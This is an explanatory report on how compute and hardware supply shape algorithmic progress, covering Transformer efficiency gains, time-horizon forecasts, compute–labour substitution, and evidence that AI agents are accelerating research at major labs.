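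In one study, researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

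The picture changed when they compared LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and text added 3.7-fold at that scale, and all other changes added about 2.6-fold:

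352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total is 3,360. The Transformer and the better rule for dividing compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger runs.

Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of new models rises by about 63% a year simply because training runs keep growing. A mixture-of-experts model's advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold regardless of size. Developers already use Transformers, so the scaling law for their models includes the growing gain over LSTMs, and adding that gain separately would count it twice.

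The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000-fold estimate. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the original was about ten times too high, which would more than account for the difference. Better data could also explain the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and cite a September 2026 podcast by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

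Plentiful hardware could help researchers discover more inventions like the Transformer. For example, a new method might be half as efficient as the current one at 10²² FLOP, but its relative efficiency might rise 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Size of the run | Efficiency compared with the current method |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 0.5 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 |
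| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4 |

A group that tests only at 10²² FLOP would probably reject the method. If chips run at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, a test at 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 840,000 H100-hours, which costs about $2 million at $2.40 an hour, or $600,000 if a glut of chips cuts the rent to $0.70. OpenAI can afford many such tests at either price, so the lower price would matter more to universities and small companies. For the largest developers, the expensive tests are at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the same fall in rent would cut the cost from about $200 million to $60 million.

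### If compute slows, algorithms may slow too

If better algorithms depend on experiments, a slowdown in hardware growth slows AI progress in two ways. Developers can't increase training compute as quickly, and they find algorithmic improvements more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large the combined effect could be.

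They measured progress with the "time horizon", a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times how long people take to do software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Efficiency improves according to:

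rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means that each further improvement is harder to find. A λ below 1 means that doubling the experiments less than doubles the progress, because some of them duplicate each other. After an adjustment that takes months, algorithms improve at a steady rate:

yearly growth in efficiency = (yearly growth in experiment compute)^(λ/β)

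Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that ratio, if experiment compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient each year. If it grows only 1.3-fold, as it might when spending is flat and chips keep improving, they become 1.28 times as efficient.

They also estimated that the time horizon is proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454 when algorithms stay the same. The table combines the two estimates, assuming that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

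| Growth in compute per year | Time horizon doubles every | If algorithms stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| 2.5-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 26 months |
| 1.3-fold | 36 months | 70 months |

Compute growing 2.5-fold a year with no new algorithms would therefore still produce faster progress than flat spending with continued research.

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The old trend implies that in 2029 models will reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month. In the forecast, they reach it in 2033, and an 80% success rate on such tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Longer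 lead times could slow compute growth in a similar way.

The 0.454 estimate comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the models used roughly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The relationship levelled off slightly among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model made little difference, as halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

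The forecast assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that matters, which may not be true. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once it could complete tasks that take people tens of hours. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast is therefore more useful as a warning about how much a hardware slowdown could slow AI progress than as a prediction of dates.

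### Chips and researchers as inputs

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. Here the inputs are research compute K and labour L:

research effort = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers with plenty of chips can try many variants of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. If σ is below 1, they are complements. In the extreme case where σ is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of a researcher's time, so extra chips don't help without enough researchers to use them.

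Suppose a developer starts with one unit of each input and a research effort of 1. It then doubles its compute and hires nobody.

With substitutes (σ = 2.58): (½ × 2^0.612 + ½)^(1/0.612) ≈ 1.47

With perfect complements (σ = 0): the smaller of 2 and 1 = 1

If the inputs to research are substitutes, the extra chips therefore add 47% to research effort, and ten times the compute would raise it 4.6-fold. If the inputs are perfect complements, neither increase in compute would raise research effort at all.

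This matters most if a glut comes from a collapse in demand. The developer in the earlier example, which kept half its budget, could still rent 1.7 times as much compute. If it also lost half its researchers, cheap hardware would at best make up for the loss. Its research effort would rise by only 3% if compute and researchers are substitutes, and would halve if they are perfect complements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58.

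They then considered that larger models might need larger experiments, so they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. Models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies near-perfect complements.

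The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. For an explosion to happen anyway, each improvement would have to make the next so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

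The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, although the second version depends on that number. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on R&D outside its final training runs as on the runs themselves.

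Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the role of compute in finding better algorithms could depend on the type of invention. Most small changes gave about the same gain at every size tested, so researchers can study them in small experiments, and the raw amount of compute is what matters. Larger changes, such as a new type of network, may need experiments close to full size.

### When AI does the research

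AI research agents change this calculation because they run on the same hardware. Whitfill and Wu count labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers a company can run. The table shows how doubling a developer's hardware changes research effort when AI initially supplies none, half or all of the labour.

| Share of labour from AI | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Perfect complements (σ = 0) |
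|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.74 | 1.50 |
| All | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The dispute over σ matters less for extra hardware as AI takes over more of the work. Once AI does everything, doubling the hardware doubles both inputs. Progress may still fall short of doubling because parallel projects duplicate each other's work. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers need hardware to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train their successors. A shortage of hardware for any of these uses could hold back progress, and so could a shortage of people for the parts of research that AI can't do.

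OpenAI's use of agents grew very quickly in 2026. The table combines OpenAI's September report with its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
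| Median researcher's use of agents per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The fourfold rise in use between August and October is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The success rates are harder to interpret because researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, and may have learned to choose tasks that agents do well. They also vary by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only a quarter of those that involved writing complex inference code.

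Agents still need little hardware compared with experiments. At $2.40 an hour per H100, $2,400 would rent 42 H100s for a day. A thousand researchers each using that much every day would need about 42,000 H100s, or 2.4% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The number is probably lower, since list prices include a profit. But if use kept doubling every month, it would pass a third of that capacity within four months, so this growth can't last long without far more chips. Dean expected a leading company to use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

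OpenAI says that compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI had also added a lot of hardware, so agents may not explain the whole increase. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month for security reasons, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that a developer could put spare chips to use within days, though the replacement work may have been less valuable.

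### Has AI research already become faster?

The best evidence that AI has sped up AI progress comes from Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment.

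Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, weighted by the time people would need. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a limited amount:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

AI can explain most of the 1.9-fold acceleration only if it also made people faster at the work they still led. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code written per day implied researchers were more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. METR (2026) also warned that published examples of AI improving algorithms are mostly successes, which makes it hard to estimate the overall effect.

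Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of the lab's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt reported that Google credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. If that is right, more hardware can raise progress above its trend without AI taking over the research. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

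### Short and long forecasts

The AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

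*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports a longer wait for agents that can replace researchers. Naam compared forecasts with the length of tasks that agents completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high for both. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so these figures are a good reason to doubt that an agent that can complete long benchmark tasks can replace a researcher. They are weaker evidence about how much agents speed up research, because agents can save a lot of time on short tasks while people direct the work.

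If the AI Futures Project is right, AI systems that do research will at first rely mostly on hardware from fabs and data centres already operating in 2027. The larger additions of 2028 and 2029 would then let them run more experiments just as their own labour became plentiful. On Erdil's timeline, people would still do part of the research throughout any glut around 2030, and cheap chips would most help companies that could afford to keep their researchers.
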